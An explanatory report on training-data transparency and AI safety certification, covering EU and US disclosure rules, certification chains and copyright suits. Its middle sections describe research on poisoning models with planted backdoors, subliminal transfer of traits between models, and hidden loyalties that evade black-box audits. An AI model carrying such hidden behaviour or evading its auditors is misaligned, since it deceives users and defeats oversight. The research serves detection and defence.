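# Training-Data Transparency and Safety Certification for AI: What Is Missing and What Could Fill the Gap

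## What training-data flows and safety certification are

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights. The developer's computers adjust the weights step by step as they process examples of text, images and sound, which are the model's training data. Training-data transparency means that people outside the developer can find out what the examples were, where they came from and what the developer did to them. Safety certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, process or organisation meets a stated safety standard.

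Training-data flows and safety certification matter most for general-purpose AI models, the European Union's term for models that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the most capable ones. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular document was used to train these models, and no outside body certifies that the models are safe.

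### How data reaches a model

A training-data flow is the path data takes from its source through collection, filtering and training into a model, and from users back into later training. Provenance is the record of who made a piece of data, where the developer got it and on what terms. Lineage is the record of what happened to the data after collection, and of which models were derived from it or from one another.

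Two forms required by EU law list the sources that leading developers draw on for training data: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5. Each company ticked the top box for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the true figures could be much higher.

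Much of that text comes from the web. Developers download Common Crawl, a nonprofit's web archive that, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), covers billions of pages. They also run their own crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they reach. OpenAI's is GPTBot and Anthropic's is ClaudeBot. A site owner can use robots.txt, a small file of instructions for crawlers, to request that either one not crawl the site. OpenAI gives its collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in December 2015, so the earliest data presumably comes from someone else's crawl, but OpenAI does not explain the start date.

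A developer can log every address its crawler visits, and a site owner can see those visits in the site's server logs but can't see whether a page survived later filtering. The public can see even less. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, found that most providers mention Common Crawl without stating which dated versions they used, and that none lists the specific sites it crawls.

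Developers also buy or license material that is not on the open web. Anthropic reports commercial licences with rightsholders, private datasets from other third parties, and "acquired physical texts". On the licensing question, OpenAI chose "other" instead of yes or no, and described partnerships that may bring access to archives and metadata. Neither company names a single private dataset. The two parties to each deal hold the contracts, and a writer whose work was sold or licensed this way may never learn of it.

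Some data exists only because a developer paid for it. OpenAI and its vendors hired experienced professionals to produce examples of real office work. People also label data and compare a model's answers, and their choices become "preference data" for later training. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that it used labelling services and paid contractors for the Claude 4 models. The developer and the vendor hold the records of this work.

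Conversations are another source of training data. OpenAI may train on what people type into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, depending on their privacy settings. Anthropic may use chats and coding sessions when a user sends feedback or gives permission, and it may add data from its own employees' work with unreleased models. Users can read their old chats and change their settings, but they cannot look up whether a particular chat was used to train a particular model.

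Finally, some training data is synthetic, meaning that other models generated it. OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and some with unnamed specialised models, both its own and other companies'. Anthropic discloses only the types of model it used, and adds that some were its own and never on the market. To know what shaped GPT-6 Astra, one would therefore also need to know what shaped the models that generated its data, such as GPT-5.4.

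#### Filtering, deduplication and mixing

Developers process raw data before training a model on it. Filters remove low-quality pages and illegal material. OpenAI mentions keyword rules, hash-matching (which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files) and classifiers, which are models that sort content into categories. Deduplication removes repeated copies. Mixing then sets the proportions of different kinds of data, such as code, mathematics and ordinary web text. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), this work has grown from fairly simple selection into long pipelines, some of which use language models to judge quality.

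At this stage, a list of sources is no longer a good guide to what the model learned from. As Islam and Zaman (2026) point out in *What Carries Forward?*, the name "Common Crawl" doesn't reveal which pages a developer kept or how it changed them. Only the developer has the filter settings, the proportions and the list of rejects. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, would add the developer's reasons to this missing information, since even a full inventory of a dataset reveals little about why anything is in it, and people need to know the reason for a choice to contest it.

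#### Training, release and the way back

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge and varied dataset. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with far less data. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Many developers now add a midtraining phase between the two. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes midtraining data as a more specialised mixture, often heavy in code, mathematics and written instructions, that is smaller than the pretraining set but larger than the post-training set.

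A developer can record which data a model was trained on at each step. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of open research models, releases the order of the data, the code and 386 saved states of the models, so anyone can regenerate the data used at any training step. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss open model, offers every training dataset for download, with versions and licences. A full record is therefore technically possible, but frontier developers do not publish one.

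After a model is released, data from its use can flow back into training. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records that from 25 September 2025 Anthropic could train on Claude.ai conversations unless the user switched this off; before then, the user had to switch it on. If a user opts out, Anthropic may still process chats that it flags for safety review or that the user reports as feedback. Model-generated text that people post online can also be collected in the next web crawl, usually without a label showing its source.

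### Three audiences for the same record

At almost every step, then, the fullest record sits with the developer. What others learn depends on who they are.

The public learns only what a developer chooses or is required to publish. Making a model's weights downloadable does little to change this. Islam and Zaman checked 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Releases with open weights but limited access to data and code met 5.2 criteria on average, compared with 16.1 for releases with substantial access to both. Islam and Zaman note that part of this difference comes from their method, because they used access to code and data both to group the releases and to score them.

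Regulators can ask for more. Annex XI of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XI*, requires a provider to document the type and provenance of its data, how it obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data, and the number of data points. The provider must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's guide *Obligations on GPAI providers*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to less detail. The European Commission's *Annex 12* lists the type and provenance of the data and the curation methods.

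Public summaries and regulatory files are both the developer's own description of its data. An auditor with enough access can check that description against the data and publish a conclusion without publishing the data. But that access usually depends on the developer's consent, and readers have to trust an auditor they cannot check. Other industries have long had the same problem, and certification is largely how they handle it.

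### From a standard to a certificate

The basic vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the two main international standards bodies. It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Either the maker or an outside body may carry out the assessment.

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. It may find, for example, that a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, but it cannot determine whether that rate is good enough. An audit examines a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, which ISO/IEC specify must exist before the audit begins. Under their rules on independence, if a company hires a consultant and controls the work, the result still counts as the company's own assessment.

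Certification adds a formal statement by a third party that the thing being assessed meets the standard. Accreditation is a similar statement about the assessor. It attests to the assessor's "competence, impartiality and consistent operation", in the ISO/IEC wording that Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project, repeats in *Accreditation*.

Standards organisations write the safety requirements for, say, an electric drill used on an American building site, and a private laboratory tests the drill against them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the US, decides which laboratories may do this work. It looks for technical ability and procedures to handle complaints and disputes, and according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* it also requires complete independence from the manufacturers and from the employers who use the products.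 If the drill passes, the laboratory authorises the manufacturer to put the laboratory's registered mark on it.

OSHA's *Definition and Requirements for a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (29 CFR 1910.7)* explains that workplace safety standards often allow employers to use only equipment that a recognised laboratory has tested or approved. A manufacturer without the laboratory's mark therefore loses those customers. Without this rule, the laboratory's verdict would only be advisory.

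So the chain has five links: a standard, an assessor, a body that approves the assessor, a certificate, and a consequence for having or lacking it. (OSHA's approval of laboratories goes by the name of "recognition", but it does the job of accreditation.)

### Why the two gaps belong together

Safety certification depends partly on how a product is made, even for a drill. A laboratory can test a drill without knowing where the copper came from, but OSHA also requires the laboratory to make follow-up inspections of actual production. A certifier of AI may likewise need to consider training data.

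For a model, the dependence on how it was made is stronger. Some safety claims are claims about data. For example, OpenAI writes that it filtered GPT-6 Astra's training text "for quality and safety", and no test of the finished model can fully confirm this. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms a claim about something that has already happened, such as the removal of certain documents, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. A certificate of model safety would probably need both, and verification requires records.

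If a safety test's questions and approved answers were in the training data, a model can pass the test and still behave badly on questions that weren't in that data. Anyone interpreting the score therefore needs to know how much the test and the training data overlap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their openness and found that none adequately discloses this overlap. Certifiers also need to look beyond the last phase of training. Islam and Zaman cite work from 2026 in which changes made during pretraining still had effects after identical post-training, although the method also needed an additional step later.

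Without training-data records, a certifier has to take an important part of the developer's case on trust. But the records do not prove that a model is safe. Nobody can read ten trillion tokens and predict how the resulting model will behave, and having open datasets does not certify Apertus 1.5 as safe. Testers can also discover dangerous behaviour in a model without knowing anything about its training data. Certification could in turn help transparency, since an accredited assessor might be allowed to see records that a developer will never publish.

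### What exists in December 2026

The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. AIAL had found 39 by early August 2026, with about 20 apparently missing. Since 2 August the EU has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). California has required a "high-level summary" of training datasets since 1 January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic hold certificates for how they manage AI risks, but the think tank CEPA notes that these do not guarantee how their models behave. California has also passed SB 813, which allows the state to designate AI auditors as independent verification organisations.

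No frontier developer publishes records that would let an outsider tell whether a given page, book or conversation was used to train its model. There is also no agreed standard for how safe a frontier model has to be, so accredited assessors have nothing to certify a model against. No outside body certifies that these models are safe, and no US or EU law requires such certification before release.

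## What hidden training data keeps outsiders from checking

A developer can reasonably argue that safety testers don't need its training data. A model does harm through its behaviour, which testers can observe directly. On this view, if a model passes enough good tests, the contents of its training data matter for copyright but not for safety.

Researchers have tested this argument, mostly by training models on data they controlled and then asking what someone without the data could have found out. How well the argument holds depends on whether the outsider is looking for planted documents, traits inherited from other models, dangerous knowledge or leaked test questions.

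### Planted documents

Data poisoning means placing text in a training set to change how the resulting model behaves. Often the aim is a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular trigger phrase appears in its input. Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. If so, poisoning gets harder as datasets grow, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text.

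*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of planted documents needed to give a model a backdoor stays nearly constant as the model and its training set grow. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up about one in 620,000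 training tokens (0.00016%).

The team chose gibberish, a fairly mild outcome, because it is easy to measure during pretraining. But when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success again depended on the number of planted examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

The implications for frontier models are less clear. Nobody has published the same experiment at their scale, and Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. A follow-up by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, is also somewhat reassuring. They planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, with no trigger. After instruction tuning (fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests), a 65-million-parameter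 model kept about 40% of the bias, while a 709-million-parameter model kept under 15%.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a backdoor, because a tester would have to happen to use the trigger. A list of web domains would not help either. Graf and colleagues showed in simulation that text planted in public comments, on pages the attacker doesn't own, can survive crawling and filtering, so the list would show only an ordinary website's domain.

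A useful disclosure would have to let an investigator search individual documents as the model received them, with the date of each copy, and describe how the developer screened for planted material. Even then, browsing would be unlikely to turn up planted documents. Large training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so 250 planted ones might be one in a million, and a random sample of a few hundred would almost certainly contain none. Search is more useful once someone has a suspicion. If a user reports that a strange phrase makes a model misbehave, an investigator with a searchable copy can find where the phrase came from and which other models trained on the same pages.

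### Traits that pass from one model to another

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model trained on data generated by a teacher model can pick up a trait from the teacher, even when the data seems unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, fine-tune a student model on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The answer is often cats. Cloud and colleagues saw this reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. A fondness for cats is harmless, but a harmful trait could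 be passed on the same way.

#### Why content filters miss it

A content filter removes text that mentions or expresses something unwanted, so it misses a trait, such as a liking for cats, that is carried by lists of numbers. In the original number experiments, the filter discarded 23–38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), but the model trained on the rest still picked up the trait.

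At least part of the signal seems to lie in which numbers the teacher favours. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with random draws that matched only how often it used each number. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in small models from the open Pythia family, but only 5–36% in four models from OLMo, another open family. So in some models, much of the trait is passed on through small differences in number frequency across the whole dataset, and there is no particular line for a filter to remove.

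#### Why shared origin matters

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Giving the teacher a trait shifts its weights a little, which slightly changes everything it produces, including lists of numbers. When a student with the same starting weights learns to reproduce those lists, training moves its weights in a similar direction, and the student acquires the trait too. Training a model with different starting weights on the same numbers moves its weights in some other direction.

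The evidence mostly fits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. Tang and colleagues ran many more combinations and found that transfer can occur without a shared origin, but is usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student in 97% of runs, with a median gain in those runs of 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, this happened in 14% of runs, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

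Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile. In their experiments it appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the weights, and disappeared when they adjusted all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with all the weights adjusted, but in a model of only 160 million parameters. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait mostly vanished if the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) differed between training and testing.

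That last kind of fragility is bad news for testers. Vo and colleagues passed a preference for owls down a chain of ten models, each a fresh copy of the same base model trained only on its predecessor's filtered numbers. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer and the tenth-generation students in 21.1%. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls at all, yet their internal activity still leaned towards the owl-loving teachers' on every question. Someone who tested them that way would have reported clean models. (Vo and colleagues ran three such chains and picked two of the starting teachers because an unusually large share of their output survived the filter, so the exact rates may not be typical.)

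#### What a disclosure would need

When training data was generated by other models, an outsider would need to know the name and version of each one, what its developer had trained or instructed it to do, and whether it shares an ancestor with the student, the model being trained. A list of web domains wouldn't help, because this data didn't come from the web. The outsider would also need the same information about models that only gave scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trait can pass through a judge model's ratings of the student's own attempts, though only for some combinations of models and traits.

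OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra is incomplete. It does not name the specialised models, even though outsiders would especially want to know the traits of a model built for a narrow purpose.

A model's weights can partly make up for missing training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified a student model's inherited traits from the changes in its weights, without seeing what it had trained on. But the method requires those weight changes and the original base model, so outsiders would still need information that is kept secret.

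### Dangerous knowledge removed before training

Hidden training data can also conceal good safety practices. If a developer removed dangerous material before training, outsiders would have trouble telling this apart from a weaker safeguard added at the end.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on a full dataset with models trained on a version without text related to biological threats. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter removed every document flagged by a keyword list, which was 8.42% of the main pretraining set and 9.36% of the final-phase set. In a gentler version, a classifier decided which flagged documents to keep in the final phase of training. Filtering with the classifier took less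 than 1% of the computation used for training.

The researchers measured the result with public biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored at about chance. These models did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

The weaker safeguard was circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. It did about as well as filtering on ordinary tests, slightly better on some questions and slightly worse on others. The difference appeared only when the researchers tampered with the models. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards could withstand. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text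 quickly disabled circuit breaking. Two models with similar test scores can therefore take very different amounts of work to make dangerous, which matters most when anyone can download the weights.

Filtered models could still use the answer when the prompt included a passage containing it, and no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

The developer's argument is stronger here than it was for planted documents. A tester can run the tampering experiment without knowing anything about the data, and each attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. But the experiment requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for the leading closed models, and its results apply only to the attacks someone has tried.

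A list of domains would not show how a developer filtered its data, because the filter works on single documents and may remove some pages of a biology site while keeping others. It would be more useful to know the topics removed, the rule for removing them, the share of documents lost at each phase, how often the developer's checks found something the filter had missed, and whether synthetic data and later training phases went through the same filter. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering, but that none gave precise details of what they filtered, how, how much, or how they judged the result. A developer could publish most of this safely, but it would be better to show the keyword list and the rejected documents only to a regulator or auditor, because an attacker could use them together as a reading list.

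### Test questions in the training data

A model can also do well on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) because the answers were in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured benchmark leakage in four open base models (models that have been pretrained but not post-trained) on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the prompt. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched the benchmark, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

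The worst case was ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in one case even preserved a typo from the official solution. It also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then recalculated each model's average with every leaked question marked wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
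|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The corrected figures may understate the models' true ability, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. They may also overstate it, because the method misses any question that a model has learned from but doesn't recite.

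Contamination may affect post-training as well. The same researchers gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, a task that called for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checks, although the task never mentions them. When solving tasks normally, it stated such hidden rules on 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, so they are less certain than the word-for-word matches. These were tests of ability, but safety tests can leak in the same way.

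Outsiders discovered all this by testing the finished models, without the training data, but they were lucky that the models recited the questions. An outsider can sometimes prove that a model has seen a test but can rarely rule it out. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a systematic review of 55 studies which concluded that no existing detection method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training.

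A list of domains might reveal that a developer crawled the site where a benchmark first appeared, which would be a clue that the model trained on the benchmark. The site's absence from the list would prove little because, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) explains, people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, and even restricted benchmarks can leak through data that another model generated.

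A report of how much the training data overlaps with each benchmark would help. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, gives a rough example. The developer searched all the models' training data for matches with 208 benchmarks, then removed matching documents for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. The highest contamination rate was 0.026% of documents, in a set of reasoning examples for fine-tuning. The paper acknowledges that the search's main weakness is that it misses paraphrased or translated questions.

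A report like this reveals almost nothing about the rest of the data, so commercial secrecy is a weak reason for withholding one. Readers would still have to trust the developer's search, but a later section covers ways to check such claims.

### Can better tests replace the data?

The developer's argument should be judged against the best available tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one of them, a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or its effect in advance. It caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. However, the backdoors in the poisoned models always produced a fixed output.

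*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a publicly released scanner, which also works by reconstructing triggers, on 18 models poisoned without a trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, even though the text it extracted from each one contained fragments of the biased content.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an auditor could find backdoors in a model without seeing its training data. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models of between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and assumed the auditor had the weights and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for. No method reliably found every backdoor. The most successful one tried a long list of candidate triggers and ranked the true trigger first in 14 of 28 set-ups, but the researchers had put the true trigger on the list themselves, which a real auditor could not do.

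*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between testing a model and reading its training data. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, to favour a particular politician's interests in harmful ways, but only under narrow conditions. They then tried five standard techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour through conversation. Auditors who didn't know which politician to ask about detected nothing, even when they knew the conditions. Auditors who knew the politician succeeded at most 17% of the time with any single technique.

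Lamerton and Roger got better results from reading the data. They had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from each training set for how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was, which would still be enough to start an investigation.

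Those poisoning rates are thousands of times the share that was enough for Souly and colleagues. At that lower rate, the same sample would almost certainly have contained no poisoned examples. The poisoned conversations were also openly harmful, and Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that subliminal methods might evade this kind of check entirely. So their result supports giving auditors the data as well as the model, but it doesn't support replacing model tests with data checks.

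More access does not always make an audit better. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing tools on models with deliberately hidden behaviours, found that the best tools for questioning a model from outside worked better than tools that read its internal activity. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found diminishing returns from deeper access to a model. For estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access. But the "data" in that title means the auditor's queries, and the experiments did not vary access to training data.

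Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier auditing game that comes closer to testing how much training data helps auditors. A team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model failed. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result can't show how much the data contributed.

The claim that testing is enough is strongest when the tester has the weights and already knows what to look for. Training data is most useful when the tester doesn't know, because it can suggest what to test. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators of frontier models rarely if ever get access to training data, although developers acknowledge that such information is important for their own confidence in their safeguards.

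## Why developers keep training data secret

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that companies usually limit what they share about their training data, and that this can conceal bad practice, such as training on copyrighted work without a licence. But developers also have legitimate reasons for some secrecy. The usual explanations are the risk of copyright lawsuits, competition, poor records, and the harm that publishing the data could do.

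### Copyright liability

A writer who sues a developer has to show that it copied her work, and often only the developer knows whether it did. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a survey for a UK impact assessment in which 22% of artists said developers had used their work for AI training, while 63% were unsure. UK law doesn't require developers to publish information about the copyrighted works they use, so an author may have no way to prove infringement without first going to court. A published list of titles would give every author on it that evidence without a court case.

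*Bartz v. Anthropic* gives an idea of what such a list can cost. The novelist Andrea Bartz and other writers sued Anthropic, which had downloaded books from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror, two online collections of pirated books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted works was fair use (the US rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission), but that building a pirate library was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion.

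The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (20 July 2026) puts Anthropic's payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, before costs and fees. That is four times the $750 minimum for ordinary infringement. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, Anthropic could in theory have lost more than $72 billion at trial. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against the settlement.

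Payment goes to rightsholders of books on the Works List, which names the eligible books that Anthropic downloaded. Some authors objected that their books were missing, but the court overruled them because only listed works count. By April 2026, rightsholders had claimed 91.3% of the works. A developer that volunteered a similar list would give lawyers proof of copying and the names of possible clients.

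The same ruling gives some developers less reason to hide their sources. Anthropic's liability came from how it got the books, so a company that bought or licensed its copies has less to fear from saying so. Disclosure still carries some risk because the law on training is unsettled. In the same week as that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta* that Meta's training on thirteen authors' books was fair use, but PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that the record contained no evidence of harm to the market for those books. Authors with such evidence might do better. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the thirteen have asked for permission to appeal. Anthropic's settlement also leaves authors free to sue over what its models produce, and over anything the company did on or after 25 August 2025.

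Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports that a federal judge told a group of writers, including the journalist John Carreyrou, to bring separate suits against Anthropic, Apple, Google, Perplexity, Nvidia and xAI. Textbook authors have proposed a class action against Meta, according to Law360's *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training*.

One company's records can even be evidence against another. Meta downloaded pirated books with BitTorrent, a system in which users upload pieces of a file to each other as they download it, and it argues that the uploading was an unavoidable part of a fair use. Rightsholders in three related cases tried to rebut this by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they had torrented pirated libraries (Van der Sar, *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*). A magistrate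 judge refused the request on 10 September 2026 (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta*, 2026). If the two companies had already published the answer, the rightsholders would not have needed the judge's permission to get it.

Companies have little reason to admit that they fear lawsuits, so the evidence for this motive comes mostly from their incentives. Wan and colleagues conclude that litigation encourages secrecy, as does Orr, and the sums in *Bartz* make that easy to believe. Fear of lawsuits explains well why no frontier developer lists the books and pages it used, but not why many developers withhold the total size of their data or the languages in it, since neither would identify anyone's work.

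### Competition

Developers can all download the same archives of the public web, so their datasets differ mainly in how each developer filters and mixes this material and which synthetic data it adds. Finding a good mixture takes expensive experiments, and a rival who learned the result could skip many of them.

IBM has published one of the few figures for the cost of data processing. According to Wan and colleagues, IBM estimates that Granite 3 8B, a small model, cost $10 million to build. Data processing took $4 million of that, twice as much as the final pretraining run. These proportions may be unusual, since Writer, which makes AI for businesses, put its model's cost at $7–8 million and listed only computing and research. IBM's figure supports the claim that a good dataset is valuable, but IBM also discloses more about its data than any other company.

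Under US law, information that is already known or easy to find out isn't a trade secret, even if a company calls it one. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nobody can tell whether an algorithm qualifies as a trade secret without examining the code, but disclosing the code could end its protection. Most companies therefore just assert secrecy, even for information that may not qualify. Outsiders have the same difficulty with training data. xAI makes a trade-secret argument in its challenge to California's disclosure law. The EU partly accepts this argument. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the public summary required by the AI Act has to take account of developers' need to protect trade secrets.

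The argument for secrecy is much stronger for some facts than for others. Knowing the exact data mixture and filter settings could plausibly save a rival money, but the use of Common Crawl is no secret. Keeping dataset size secret can hardly be vital either, because Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer all disclosed it for the models that Wan and colleagues examined.

Competition can also reward openness. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's legal and safety risks, so it may ask where the training data came from. IBM advertises to such customers by pointing out that some other models were trained on pirated data. Wan and colleagues found that the four companies selling mainly to businesses scored about five times as high as the others on openness about how they build their models. Amazon, one of the four, still disclosed little about its data, so business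 customers evidently don't always insist on disclosure.

### Lost records

A developer can't disclose a licence or an origin that it never knew. People copy public datasets, merge them and upload them again under new names, and they often lose the records of the data's origins and licences.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and legal experts, measured this in several audits. The first, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), traced 1,858 text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. More than 70% had no stated licence on GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code, models and data. Of the licences that Hugging Face did show, 66% were in a different use category from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one.

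*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the group's work to speech and video. It reviewed nearly 4,000 datasets and compared each one's licence with the terms of its original sources. The licence and the source terms were inconsistent for more than 55% of the content. Only 25% of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% of the text, measured in tokens, carried some non-commercial restriction from a source. Often the restriction applied because a model from OpenAI or another company had generated some of the text, under terms that forbid using the output to compete. Even a developer with perfect records might therefore prefer not to publish them, since they could show that it had broken a rival's terms.

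Permission can also change after a developer has copied a page. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three open datasets. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in those datasets came from sites whose robots.txt file fully barred at least one AI-related crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5–7% overall and 20–33% among the largest sites. A useful record therefore needs the date each page was copied as well as the page's address. Outsiders could do this audit only because the datasets were open, and a developer may not want its own data examined in the same way.

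Those figures are now out of date, but audits from 2026 found similar problems. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one link had no declared licence. Permissive licences, which allow almost any use, survived to the end of the chain 95.1% of the time. Every category of licence with stricter conditions, such as a ban on commercial use, survived less than 7% of the time.

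The small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 applications use, is labelled Apache-2.0, a permissive licence. But nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence, and three are licensed on the condition that anyone who builds on them keeps the same terms. The dataset Books3 is a worse case. It contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under MIT, another permissive licence.

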